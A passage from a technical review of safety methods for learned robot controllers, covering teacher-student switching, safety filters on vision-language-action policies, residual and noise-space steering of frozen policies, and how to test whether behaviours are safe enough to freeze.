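Here s is a list of measurements, such as positions and speeds, each taken relative to its target value. P is a fixed matrix that weights each measurement and each pair of measurements. With two measurements, the states that meet this condition form an ellipse. Cao and colleagues compute P so that the ellipse fits inside the limits the engineers set.

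Suppose the packing arm should stay within 0.6 m of its planned path and move away from it at no more than 1.2 m/s. Let x be its distance from the path and v its speed away from it. A suitable matrix P has the rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), which gives:

sᵀPs = 4x² + 2xv + v²

The teacher takes over when this value reaches a threshold ε below 1. It then keeps control for a set number of steps, the dwell time τ. In the cart-pole experiment, ε was 0.6 and τ was 10. With that threshold, the arm would behave as follows:

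| x (m) | v (m/s) | sᵀPs | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.3 (returning) | 0.27 | student |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.36 | student |
| 0.3 | 0.3 (moving away) | 0.63 | teacher |
| 0.5 | 0.3 (moving away) | 1.39 | outside the envelope |

In the first three rows, the arm is equally far from its path, and which controller runs it depends only on its direction of movement, because of the middle term, 2xv. In the last row, the arm is within both of the engineers' limits but already outside the envelope, because the envelope is an ellipse and can't fill the corners of the rectangle those limits form.

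### A fixed rule with changing gains

When the teacher takes over, it aims for a point a quarter as far from the target state as the robot is now, rather than the target itself. An arm with distance and speed (0.3, 0.3) therefore gets the goal (0.075, 0.075). The teacher's action is its gains multiplied by the difference between the current state and this goal, which is 0.225 for both distance and speed. With both gains at −2, the arm accelerates by −2 × 0.225 − 2 × 0.225 = −0.9 m/s², so it brakes and starts to turn back.

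These gains change with the state, because a tilted pole responds to a push differently from an upright one. A program puts the latest state into the equations of motion and solves for new gains, usually in 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. It runs all the time, even while the student is in control, so that gains are ready when the monitor needs them. The frozen part, which learning does not change, is the design rule: the equations, the safety conditions and the procedure for solving them.

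The teacher also supplies training data. The student's action is the sum of a fixed linear part and a learned part. Suppose the fixed part gives −0.6 m/s² and the learned part gives +0.5, so the student proposes −0.1 while the teacher applies −0.9. The program then replaces the learned part's +0.5 with −0.9 − (−0.6) = −0.3 in the stored data. If the student learns to output −0.3, it will brake as hard as the teacher did.

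The student's reward also has a safety term, which compares the next value of sᵀPs with the value a simple physical model predicts for the fixed part acting alone. The reward increases the further the student moves the state towards the middle of the envelope.

Cao and colleagues prove that, under the teacher, each step multiplies the squared distance to the goal by no more than a fixed factor and the robot stays inside the envelope. The appendix seems to give this factor as 0.95 for the cart-pole and 0.99 for the walking robot, although its symbols don't match those in the proof. If so, the guaranteed reduction after ten steps is about 40% for the cart-pole but only about 10% for the walking robot. The student could then regain control close to the threshold, and the teacher might have to step in again almost at once.

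### A cart-pole and a walking robot

The first test used a simulated cart that balances a pole. The safety limits required the cart to stay within 0.9 m of the centre and the pole within 0.8 radians (46°) of upright. Cao and colleagues trained the student with random pushes and varying friction, then moved it to a second simulation with friction outside the training range. They compared three versions: the student without further training, the student learning without a teacher, and the full SeC-Learning Machine. They tested the two learning versions after only two, three, four and five episodes, aiming to see them at their least reliable. In the plotted runs, the full system never exceeded the safety limits, while both other versions did.

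The second test used a real Unitree A1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. The student had learned in simulation to walk at 0.6 m/s, and on the real robot it had to walk at 0.35 m/s. The safety rules limited several measurements:

- forward speed to between 0 and 0.7 m/s
- body height to within 0.12 m of the target, 0.24 m
- heading to within 0.2 radians
- turning speed to 0.3 radians per second

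The unmodified student broke the safety limits on the real robot, as did a student that had trained there for 20 episodes of 15 seconds without a teacher. The SeC-Learning Machine stayed within the limits in its 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th episodes. In another run of the 20th episode, the team switched the teacher off, and a video shows the student walking safely after five minutes of practice.

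Cao and colleagues present these results as plots and videos of individual runs, with no count of violations over many runs. A student can't have learned much in its first episode, so the first-episode result mainly shows what the teacher can do. The experiment has no run with the teacher alone to measure how much the student adds. It also doesn't test forgetting, because the student was already unsafe when it reached the real robot and nobody retested it at the old speed afterwards.

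### Real-DRL and the missing baseline

In *Real-DRL*, three members of the group (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) later filled the first of these gaps. They tested the teacher alone, and several rival methods, on a simulated four-legged robot crossing uneven ground with patches of ice and moving obstacles. Their student can learn from scratch, and they chose the test models after 4,500 episodes.

| Method | Outcome | Waypoints reached | Time | Energy |
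|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL (reward for stability, no fallback) | fell | 0 | – | – |
| Phy-DRL (student's method, no teacher) | collided | 1 | – | – |
| Runtime assurance | fell | 2 | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | collided | 2 | – | – |
| Teacher alone | finished | 4 | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | finished | 4 | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

The teacher alone completed the course safely, so the safe result didn't depend on learning. Adding the student made the robot 18% faster and cut its energy use by 19%. The table reports only one outcome for each method, which is weak evidence for ranking them.

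Two of the methods that failed, runtime assurance and Neural Simplex, also had a physics-based fallback. Mao and colleagues argue that such designs are based on the assumption that the fallback is safe, which is mistaken when ice or rough ground makes its physical model wrong. The teacher in their own system updates its model from the latest sensor readings.

Real-DRL also changes how the student uses the teacher's data. It keeps the teacher's recoveries in a separate memory and draws more of them into each training batch as the robot nears the edge of its envelope. Near-accidents are rare, so ordinary random sampling would mostly miss them. In the paper's example of a five-item batch, all five items come from the teacher's memory when sᵀPs is near 1.

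The team tested a real robot by dropping loads of about 4 pounds (1.8 kg) on its back, kicking it, pushing it sideways and disturbing the student's commands. In one test, the computing platform also had a real fault and stopped responding properly. According to the paper, the robot stayed safe throughout, though again the evidence is a video.

### Filters that correct every action

A switch temporarily replaces the whole policy, whereas a safety filter changes only the unsafe part of an action. A filter can also be applied to the output of a policy that somebody else trained. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) applied a filter called ATACOM to the output of two large pretrained robot policies, Octo and π0.

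ATACOM needs the robot's state, a model of how it moves, and a formula for each safety limit, such as "the gripper's height above the table must not be negative". At each step it calculates the directions in which the robot can move without breaking a limit, and reshapes the policy's command to fit them:

safe action = drift correction + error correction + B(s) × policy's action

The matrix B(s) does the reshaping. Near the table, it can restrict downward movement while still letting the gripper slide sideways. The drift correction accounts for motion that would happen without any command, and the error correction pulls the robot back if a disturbance has pushed it past a limit. The filter can run at 60 steps per second even if the policy produces new actions only 15 times per second.

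Of these studies, the air hockey experiment comes closest to testing a filter during fine-tuning. Tölle and colleagues fine-tuned Octo for 50,000 steps on 500 demonstrations of a KUKA arm hitting a puck into a goal. The arm had to keep its mallet on the table surface, avoid hitting the table with its other parts and respect its joint limits. They tested five training checkpoints, each over 500 simulated episodes. Without the ATACOM filter, Octo heavily violated these constraints, although all its demonstrations were safe. With the filter, it violated none at any checkpoint, and its success rate rose about as much with training.

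The filter kept the arm's movements safe without making the policy itself safe. Tölle and colleagues didn't start from a safe policy, so their test doesn't show whether fine-tuning would have destroyed safe behaviour. They report that the filtered policy also kept to the limits on a real arm.

In three pick-and-place tasks with π0 on a real Franka arm, the filter prevented every collision with the table and obstacles. Successful runs took an average of 25 seconds with the filter and 23 without it. On the easiest task, the arm succeeded more often with the filter because it no longer hit the table and could line up its grasp better. However, the researchers drew the boxes around the obstacles themselves in each test.

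AEGIS, from *VLSA* by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), tries to find the obstacle automatically. A vision-language model uses the instruction and its view of the scene to identify the one object most likely to get in the way. Other programs locate that object and enclose it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. The gripper has its own ellipsoid. If h is the gap between the two, AEGIS allows h to shrink by at most 10h per second, so the gripper may approach at up to 0.5 m/s when the gap is 5 cm and up to 0.1 m/s when it is 1 cm. AEGIS picks the permitted action closest to the one the VLA proposed.

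Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on a VLA called π0.5 in 1,600 simulated episodes, with obstacles near the target or directly in the arm's path. These are the results when the gripper could both move and rotate:

| Task set | Collision-free, without → with AEGIS | Task success, without → with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% → 68.0% | 59.3% → 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% → 76.5% | 60.0% → 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% → 71.3% | 57.5% → 72.5% |
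| Long | 16.5% → 59.8% | 54.3% → 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |

Avoiding obstacles usually helped the arm complete the task too, since an arm that knocks things over can block its own target. The long tasks were the exception. After a detour, the arm can end up in positions that are rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the VLA may fail to resume the task.

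The arm still hit something in 31% of episodes. AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper won't collide, but the proof holds only if the ellipsoid covers the whole obstacle. The vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, and the program sometimes misplaced the ellipsoid or made it too small. One likely cause of the small ellipsoids is a step that discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the arm's elbow can still hit things.

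### Does run-time correction hide forgetting?

Anisimov and colleagues object that a filter can hide forgetting, but they accept that it can guarantee safety even after unrestricted fine-tuning. They argue that the guarantee doesn't extend to the policy itself, so the robot depends on the filter for as long as it runs.

The reply is that only executed actions can hurt anyone. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues take this view of Simplex in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). They don't expect engineers to be able to verify a large learned controller completely, so they propose letting it control the robot only while the monitor can confirm that the conditions for safe operation hold.

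Phan and colleagues found strong evidence that a policy can come to depend on its backup. They trained policies to balance a pendulum for a million steps. Whenever a policy proposed an unrecoverable action, the backup's action replaced it, both on the pendulum and in the training data. When they tested the policies without the backup, all 1,000 runs ended in an unrecoverable action, after about 15 steps on average. This happened with both learning algorithms they tried. A policy trained only on corrected actions gets no data about the results of its own unsafe actions, so it doesn't learn to avoid them.

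The SeC-Learning Machine replaces actions in much the same way, yet its student walked safely without the teacher. Its earlier training, fixed linear part and safety reward may explain the difference. But that result comes from a video demonstration, while Phan and colleagues ran 1,000 tests per policy.

Phan and colleagues also found a remedy. When the backup intervenes, they store the policy's unsafe proposal with a large penalty and never carry it out, so that the policy itself learns to be safer. Pendulum policies trained this way made no unrecoverable move in 1,000 runs. The simulated rover, tested without its backup, proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 of 1,000 runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards. It also reached its target in 970 runs, up from 865.

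Masked forgetting matters even if nobody removes the filter, because real filters miss some dangerous proposals. Suppose a filter misses one in 1,000. If the packing arm's policy makes one dangerous proposal a day, a dangerous movement gets through about once every three years. If fine-tuning raises that to 100 a day, one gets through about every ten days, and until the first one does, the arm's safety record looks unchanged.

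Engineers can check for this by testing the policy in simulation, without its filter, after every update. Counting how often the backup intervenes during normal work is a weaker check, because a low count in a warehouse may only mean that few people came near the arm that week. In Real-DRL's cart-pole test, the teacher was rarely active after episode 50, but there the student was constantly practising keeping the pole upright.

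### When the switch, the sensors or the physical model fail

The switch can fail if the software is late or has crashed. Nesti and colleagues guard against this by running the learned controller and the safe controller in separate virtual machines on one board, so that a fault or cyberattack in the first can't easily reach the second. In a test on a real pendulum, their monitor checked the state every 2 milliseconds and could hand over to the safe controller if the neural network's output was late. The slowest output took 3.98 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond interval at which the controller needed one.

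The monitor may also detect the danger one step too late. Nesti and colleagues point out that a single bad command could move the pendulum from a safe state to one from which the safe controller can't recover. A monitor should therefore check the predicted next state. Theirs checked only the current state because computing time was limited, but they never saw this failure in their experiments.

The SeC-Learning Machine has the same weakness. With the settings that Cao and colleagues list, their proof applies only if sᵀPs is below about 0.73 when the teacher takes over. If one action by the student takes the value from just under 0.6 to 0.8, the teacher may still save the robot, but the proof no longer applies. Mao and colleagues leave a buffer zone at the edge of the safe region to allow for delays in computing, communication and the motors.

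A sensor error is harder to guard against because the monitor and the teacher normally rely on the same readings. Suppose the packing arm is 0.4 m from its path and moving away at 0.3 m/s, which puts sᵀPs at 0.97, but a faulty sensor reports 0.25 m. The monitor calculates 0.49 and leaves the student in control, even though the arm is at the edge of the envelope. Zheng and colleagues note more generally that a monitor is no more reliable than the information it receives about the world. If the camera doesn't detect a person, s contains no information about that person.

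The physical model can be wrong too. If a heavier gripper halves the packing arm's braking power, its stopping distance from 1 m/s grows from 0.25 m to 0.5 m, and a teacher that still uses the old figure will brake too late. Cao and colleagues assume that the error in their model grows only slowly with distance from the teacher's goal. Their proof also needs the error to be zero at the goal, which this assumption doesn't ensure. The goal (0.075, 0.075), for example, includes a speed, so the arm can't stay there. Real-DRL assumes only that the error stays below a fixed maximum. It also estimates the error while the robot runs and adds a correcting action if the estimate is too large.

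Finally, the program that computes the teacher's gains may not find a solution in time. Cao and colleagues report that they used a less reliable version of their solver on the robot because exchanging data with the more reliable one took too long. A walking robot might fall over without new gains, whereas a packing arm could just stop.

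## Training a small policy around a frozen large one

Engineers can change a policy's actions with a fixed rule, as a safety filter does, or train a small policy to change them. The large base policy stays frozen while the small one learns either to add a correction to each action or to choose the numbers, normally random, from which the base policy generates it. Both methods have greatly improved robots' success rates after little practice, and switching off the small policy restores the original behaviour. But the two policies together behave differently from the base policy alone, so the combination needs its own safety test, and the main studies measured only how well the robot did its task.

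### Adding a correction to each action

In residual learning, the robot carries out the sum of two actions:

action = base policy's action + correction

*Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ResFiT, a version that learns fast enough to train on a real robot. The base policy plans many time steps at once. On a robot with 29 controllable joints, each plan contains 870 numbers, which is too many to improve by trial and error. The small policy corrects one time step at a time, so it chooses only 29 numbers at each step.

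ResFiT works as follows:

1. The engineers train the base policy to imitate human demonstrations, then freeze it.
2. The robot runs the base policy with small random offsets added to its actions, and stores what happens.
3. The small policy starts to act. At each step it receives the camera images, the joint positions and the base policy's action, and it outputs a correction.
4. At the end of each attempt, a person marks it as a success (reward 1) or a failure (reward 0).
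5. A critic learns to predict the future reward of the complete action, and the small policy learns to output corrections that the critic rates highly. Half of the training data comes from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own attempts.

If the base policy commands a finger joint to bend to 40° and the small policy adds 3°, the critic rates a bend of 43°, because that is what the robot does. The same 3° correction might complete one grasp and crush the object in another.

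ResFiT reuses stored attempts many times. On one simulated task it needed about 200,000 steps, compared with 40 million for an earlier residual method that learned only from fresh attempts.

### Fifteen minutes of practice on a humanoid

Ankile and colleagues tested ResFiT on a wheeled humanoid with two arms and five-fingered hands. In one task, the robot picked up a small woolly ball and put it in a box. The base policy had learned from about 1,000 demonstrations with four objects, and the team chose the ball because the policy handled it worst. In the other, the robot passed a soft package from its right hand to its left and put the package in a box.

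| Task | Practice attempts | Robot time | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woolly ball | 134 | about 15 minutes | 14% | 64% |
| Package handover | 343 | about 76 minutes | 23% | 64% |

These percentages are consistent with 22 test runs per policy. The team ran both policies from the same starting positions, and the evaluator didn't know which policy was running.

Sensors in the robot's wrists limited the force it could apply, and a separate program stopped it from hitting itself. Ankile and colleagues also describe the frozen base policy as an "implicit safety constraint". Policies they trained without a base policy became faster and more aggressive, which made them unsuitable for real robots. That is a good reason to prefer residual learning to training from scratch, but they don't report counts of collisions or excessive forces that would show how much safer it is.

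Ankile and colleagues note that the small policy can't discover a fundamentally different strategy while it stays close to the base policy. If the base policy reaches across the space where a person stands, small corrections are unlikely to make the robot take another route.

### A correction trained only in simulation

In June 2026, Kim, Saito and colleagues showed in *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* that a correction can also work on a real robot without any practice on it. Their base policy was GR00T-N1.5, a VLA they had fine-tuned on 30 demonstrations per task.

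A simulated camera image looks different from a real one, so a correction that depends on images often fails on the real robot. Kim and colleagues avoided this by giving the small policy only the position and orientation of the relevant objects, the robot's own position and the VLA's proposed action, instead of images. To let the small policy practise in simulation, they replayed the human demonstrations there and trained a second VLA on the simulated images. Because both VLAs learned from the same movements, they made similar mistakes, such as stopping short of the target.

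On the real robot, a program estimates the objects' positions from camera images. To prepare the small policy for errors in these estimates, the team shifted the simulated positions by up to 5 mm in each direction and hid them 10% of the time, so the policy also learned what to do when the program loses track of an object.

The team then froze both policies and tested them on a real Franka arm, with 20 runs per task:

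| Task | VLA alone | VLA with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 7 | 17 |
| Put a cube in a bowl | 9 | 16 |
| Stack two cubes | 7 | 15 |
| Close a drawer | 14 | 20 |
| Stand a cup upright | 5 | 8 |
| Total out of 100 | 42 | 76 |

The simulated errors mattered a lot. Without the shifts and hidden positions, the total was only 52. A correction that used images scored 47, hardly better than the VLA alone.

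Kim and colleagues reported success and speed. Successful runs took 9–22% less time with the correction, which improves productivity but could put a person standing nearby at more risk.

The design may also have a weakness that these tests couldn't reveal. The small policy gets information only about objects the engineers choose, and people aren't among them. The team found that its correction is strongest when the VLA's action points away from the goal. If a hand is in the way and the VLA starts to steer the arm around it, the small policy can't distinguish the detour from an ordinary mistake and may push the arm back towards the cube and the hand. The robot might then fail to avoid the hand even though the frozen VLA's actions would still steer around it.

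### When a 1 cm correction causes a collision

Engineers can limit the size of the corrections. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, scaled each correction to lie between −ξ and ξ, and adjusted ξ during training. Such a limit keeps the robot's actions close to those of the base policy, but even a small change can be unsafe.

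Suppose the limit is 1 cm and the base policy moves the gripper past a glass with 5 cm to spare. If the small policy moves the gripper 1 cm closer, 4 cm remain. If the base policy leaves only 0.5 cm, the same correction is still within the limit, but the gripper hits the glass and pushes it 0.5 cm.

Corrections can also add up. In Ankile and colleagues' simulated tasks with a Franka arm, the robot received 20 commands per second, each a change in position. If every command included a 1 cm correction in the same direction, the arm would cross a 5 cm clearance in a quarter of a second, unless the base policy steered back. Their humanoid received target angles for its joints, so corrections didn't accumulate in this way. But the distance that a limit on angles allows depends on the joint. A 1° correction at the shoulder moves a hand 0.7 m away by about 1.2 cm, while the same correction at a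 finger joint moves only the fingertip, and by much less.

The 5 mm shifts in Kim and colleagues' training reflect the typical accuracy of their depth camera. When the clearance is also 5 mm, the measurement error can be as large as the gap.

Some methods have no fixed limit at all. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues of the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a small policy to rewrite a frozen VLA's actions, with a penalty for departing from them. The small policy minimises:

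−(expected reward) + β × (distance from the VLA's action)²

If each centimetre of departure adds 0.1 to the expected reward and β is 0.05, the best departure is 0.1/(2 × 0.05) = 1 cm. If each centimetre adds 0.5, the best departure is 5 cm. A large enough reward therefore outweighs the penalty, as it does in EWC. The method raised success at inserting a screw from 20% to 65% and made the hardest part of some tasks up to three times faster. For the packing arm, a similar reward for speed could outweigh the penalty just when a person is close.

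A more useful limit would shrink as the gripper approaches an obstacle. A safety filter can provide such a limit, but it has to check the corrected action, because checking only the base policy's action would miss the correction.

### How noise becomes an action

A diffusion policy generates actions from random numbers, called noise. To train one, engineers add noise to the actions in human demonstrations, and a neural network learns to remove it. To act, the policy starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until an action is left. Different noise can lead to different actions, so the policy can learn several ways of doing the same task.

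In some diffusion policies, the starting noise is the only random part, so the same observation and noise always give the same action. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) uses this property in a method called DSRL, which freezes the diffusion policy and trains a small policy to choose the noise.

Suppose a frozen policy has learned to carry a box past a pillar on either side. Its noise input is a single number, with negative values taking the box to the left and positive values to the right. The left route succeeds 30% of the time and the right one 90%. With random noise, the robot uses each route half the time and succeeds 60% of the time. If the small policy learns to choose positive numbers, success rises to 90%, even though the frozen policy hasn't changed and the robot has learned no new movement.

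The small policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with noise as its action. One version of DSRL speeds this up with two critics. The first learns from the robot's attempts how good each movement is. The second learns how good each noise value is by running the frozen policy on random noise and scoring the resulting movement with the first critic. This second step doesn't require the robot to move, and an attempt with one noise value also provides information about all the others that lead to the same movement. On one simulated task, this halved the number of steps the robot needed.

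### From two successes in ten to nine

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested DSRL on real Franka arms. For the cube task, they steered a diffusion policy they had trained on ten demonstrations. For the toaster and spoon tasks, they steered π0, a VLA with 3.3 billion weights that generates its actions from noise in a similar way.

| Task | Practice attempts | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
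| Put a cube in a bowl | about 40 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Turn on a toaster | 80 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Put a spoon on a plate | 65 | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Saving computation is a major reason for freezing the large policy. The team trained the small policy for π0 on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Low-rank adaptation of π0 needs at least 22.5 GB, and training all its weights needs 70 GB.

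DSRL seems safer than residual learning in one respect, because it can only select from movements the frozen policy produces, whereas a residual correction can create a movement that policy would never make. But DSRL can still make a rare movement common. Suppose the operator swung the arm quickly past someone's hand in one demonstration out of a hundred. The frozen policy might do this about once in a hundred runs. If the fast swing earns the most reward, the small policy can learn to always choose the noise that produces it.

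It isn't clear whether DSRL or a residual method learns better. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' simulated tests, DSRL greatly improved π0 and a residual method barely did. However, they used an earlier residual method, and ResFiT was 200 times as fast as that method. Its poor result may therefore be due more to its training algorithm than to the idea of adding corrections.

### Noise unlike the training data

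A diffusion policy trains on noise that follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so 99.7% of the values lie between −3 and 3. If the small policy chooses a noise value of 20, the frozen policy receives an input that practically never occurred in training.

In *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, Simsir and Oguz (2026) used DSRL to steer a simulated half-cheetah and allowed noise values of up to 100. As training continued, the small policy output larger and larger values, and the robot's performance fell. The critic can contribute to this because its estimates are least reliable for noise values that were rare in its training data.

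Wagenmaker and colleagues ran DSRL differently. They had already recognised the problem and limited each number, to between −1.5 and 1.5 for the half-cheetah. The experiment is therefore good evidence that steering needs a limit, but doesn't show that DSRL fails with its recommended settings.

Limiting each noise value separately still allows unusual combinations. For π0 on the real arm, DSRL chose 32 numbers between −2.5 and 2.5. A vector of 32 random noise values has a typical length of √32 ≈ 5.7, but the length reaches 14.1 if every number is at its limit. Unusual noise doesn't always cause trouble, though. π0 normally takes separate noise for each time step in its plan, but Wagenmaker and colleagues gave it the same 32 numbers for every step. The robot did well even though random noise would almost never repeat like that.

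Performance can also fall for other reasons. In *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies*, Ni, Zhao and Song (2026) trained a small policy to steer all 28 noise numbers in a simulated task with a can. This helped at first, but success then dropped to 30%. When the small policy controlled only the eight directions that most affected the robot's movement, and the rest stayed random, success ended at 91%. Controlling fewer directions may simply have been easier to learn. The team trained each version only once, so part of the gap may be chance.

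### A limit on the average shift

Simsir and Oguz's method, LP-DS, starts with random noise ε and adds a learned shift Δ:

noise = ε + Δ

The small policy chooses the shift after seeing both the robot's state and ε. It tries to maximise:

expected reward − α × (‖Δ‖² − δ)

Here ‖Δ‖² is the squared length of the shift and δ is its allowed average, usually 0.35. The program adjusts α during training. If the average squared shift is 0.5, α rises and large shifts are penalised more. If the average is 0.2, α falls and the small policy can steer more strongly. Unlike the fixed β in *RL Token*, α keeps growing for as long as the average is above δ.

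An average squared shift of 0.35 corresponds to a length of about 0.59. In the simulated can task, the noise consists of 28 numbers and has a typical length of 5.3, so the shift is about a ninth as long as the noise.

LP-DS did better than DSRL and three other methods on most simulated tasks. On a two-legged walking robot, it earned a reward of about 5,000, compared with about 4,000 for the best of the others. When Simsir and Oguz removed the penalty in a task with a robotic hand, training became unstable and success fell.

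They also tested LP-DS on a real Franka arm after training the small policy in simulation. Successful runs rose from 18 to 33 out of 40 for picking up and placing a cube, and from 11 to 17 out of 20 for hanging a mug on a holder. They compared LP-DS only with the frozen policy, so these tests don't show how much the limit helped.

LP-DS can also preserve more of the frozen policy's variety than DSRL. In a simulated obstacle course with several routes to the goal, DSRL settled on a single route. LP-DS kept many routes with δ = 0.01, but concentrated on a few similar paths with δ = 0.3. A robot that can still take several routes has an alternative when a person blocks one.

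### Why staying close to familiar noise isn't enough

The limit in LP-DS keeps the frozen policy's inputs familiar, but these inputs can still produce dangerous actions. Suppose the frozen policy makes an unsafe movement whenever one of its noise numbers is above 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. Shifting that number by 0.59, which the limit allows, raises the probability to about 4%.

The limit also applies only to the average over all states. The small policy could leave the noise unchanged in nine states out of ten and use a squared shift of 3.5 in the tenth. The average would still be 0.35, but the shift in the tenth state would be 1.87 and the probability of the unsafe movement there would be 32%. If a person is nearby in the tenth state, the policy is dangerous even though it meets the limit, just as a robot can meet an average cost limit despite a work shift with many violations.

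Simsir and Oguz themselves write that robots with LP-DS still need safety checks, monitoring and tests for each task.

### Switching the small policy off

Engineers can easily undo the training with these methods. They set the correction to zero in ResFiT, set the shift to zero in LP-DS, and go back to random noise in DSRL. The base policy then responds to each observation exactly as it did before. Averaging the old and new weights can't be undone this way, so engineers who use it have to keep a copy of the old policy.

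Switching off the small policy restores the base policy, but the robot is still in the situation the small policy created. If the small policy has brought the gripper within 0.3 cm of a glass at high speed, the base policy's training data may include nothing similar. It would be safer to stop the robot first and switch policies from a position that the training data covers.

The switch also stops working if engineers later train the improvement into the base policy. Xiao and colleagues do this as the last stage of their method, and Kim and colleagues tried it as an extra step. Both use successful runs of the corrected policy as new demonstrations. Engineers can then return to the original behaviour only if they kept the original weights.

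A safety test of the frozen policy alone is little evidence of how the robot will behave while the small policy is on. The packing arm's frozen policy moves at 0.2 m/s when a person is 0.2 m away, which is within its limit of 0.25 m/s. If a small policy can add up to 0.1 m/s, the arm may reach 0.3 m/s. Capping the correction at 0.05 m/s would keep the arm within its limit at this distance, but at 0.24 m the frozen policy already moves at 0.24 m/s, so the arm could still reach 0.29 m/s. Engineers have to test the combined policy and retest it whenever they retrain the small one.

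Practice can also be risky. Xiao and colleagues found that performance fell at first, because the corrections took the robot into worse situations than the base policy would have reached. An engineer who tests only the finished policy would miss any accidents during this stage.

### Counting violations

ResFiT, DSRL, LP-DS and Kim et al. did not measure safety violations. Their base policies started with success rates between 14% and 75% on the real robots, and nobody had shown that those policies were safe. The experiments therefore can't show whether a small policy preserves safe behaviour.

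Ankile and colleagues could have measured this with little extra work. Their humanoid already had force limits and a self-collision check, so they could have counted how often these were triggered with and without the correction. Their paired tests would also work for comparing safety if the evaluator recorded contacts and near misses as well as successes.

Two later studies add safety rules when using a frozen policy and measure whether the robot obeys them. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization* (Chen, Ruan and Kingston, 2026) describes a program that searches for suitable noise while the robot is running. The program predicts where each candidate movement would take the robot and adjusts the noise to avoid collisions, while keeping the length of the noise vector close to normal. Among the candidates that satisfy the rules, it picks the one whose noise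 has changed least. Chen, Ruan and Kingston report that the robot obeyed the rules more often with this method than when it chose the best of several random movements.

*Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, November 2026) shows why freezing a policy isn't enough when conditions change. It tests a frozen diffusion policy for moving a can under five added constraints that were missing from its demonstrations, with 200 simulated runs for each. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot finished the task without breaking the constraint. The last column gives the share of runs with a violation under the constraint each method broke most often.

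| Method | Moving obstacle | Fast obstacle | Effort limit | Ceiling and wall | Pillar | Most violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 34% | 28% | 0% | 8% | 17% | 73.5% |
| Safety filter | 61% | 49% | 37% | 47% | 53% | 2.5% |
| Noise optimisation | 59% | 43% | 26% | 42% | 47% | 1.5% |
| CAST | 89% | 85% | 70% | 79% | 86% | 0.5% |

Freezing preserved what the policy had learned, but the policy still violated one of the new constraints in almost three quarters of runs. Noise optimisation, which searches for noise that makes the policy satisfy the constraint, nearly eliminated violations but often failed to complete the task.

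CAST, Moroncelli and Roveda's method, draws eight movements from the frozen policy and predicts how the robot would move under each, including while it brakes or comes to rest. It rejects every movement that would break the constraint, and a critic picks the most promising of the rest. If none remain, a safety filter or a backup such as braking takes over. Because the check comes first, the critic can't trade safety for reward, as it can in FOSP's selection rule. A wrong estimate from the critic may make the robot fail its task, but it can't make an approved movement unsafe. The prediction still has to be accurate, and someone has to specify the constraint.

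An approved movement can also lead to a dead end, where the frozen policy cannot produce a safe next movement. In a test with a simulated one-wheeled robot, an extended version of CAST looked several decisions ahead and raised safe successes from 81% to 99%. It could still choose only from movements that the frozen policy was likely to produce. If steering has already reduced a policy to one route, as DSRL did on the obstacle course, there may be no safe alternative when something blocks the way.

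## Deciding which behaviours are safe enough to freeze

CAST can reject a dangerous movement only if somebody has specified what counts as dangerous. Engineers face the same problem before they freeze anything, because freezing preserves unsafe behaviour as faithfully as safe behaviour. They have four main tests to choose from:

| Test | What a pass establishes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden actions | The policy never chooses a listed action in a listed state | A label for every action in every risky state |
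| Average-cost limit | Violations stay under the limit on average | A cost that matches the physical hazard |
| Reachability analysis | The robot can still avoid harm from its current state | A model of how the robot and people move, or a network trained to replace one |
| Repeated trials | The failure rate is probably below a certain value | Many independent runs in realistic conditions |

SafeAdapt used the first test, and Josifovski and colleagues used the second on their KUKA arm. An average-cost limit above zero permits some violations. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* that if the limit is zero, small estimation errors can make even a safe policy appear to exceed it, because an expected cost can't be negative. They instead use reachability, which gives a number whose sign shows whether the robot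 can stay safe.

### Can the robot still avoid harm?

The packing arm from the first section moves at 1 m/s when a person is 1 m away, 0.5 m/s at half a metre, and so on. These speeds all obey the rule against moving faster than 0.25 m/s with a person within 0.25 m. But suppose the person and the arm are moving towards each other, the person is walking at 1.6 m/s, and the arm can slow down by only 2 m/s every second. If they start 1 m apart, they are within 0.25 m after a third of a second, when the arm is still moving at 0.34 m/s.

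The arm braked as hard as it could throughout, so no other policy could have obeyed the rule from that starting point. To obey it, the arm would have had to be moving at 0.93 m/s or slower when the person was 1 m away.

Reachability analysis does this calculation for every state. Let the margin ℓ(s) be positive in a safe state and negative in a violation. The value of a state is then:

V(s) = the highest, over all policies, of the lowest margin from now on

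If V(s) is zero or more, at least one policy can keep the robot safe. In the example, the lowest margin is the speed limit minus the arm's speed when the person comes within 0.25 m, which is 0.25 − 0.34 = −0.09 m/s. The arm hasn't broken the rule yet, but it can no longer avoid doing so.

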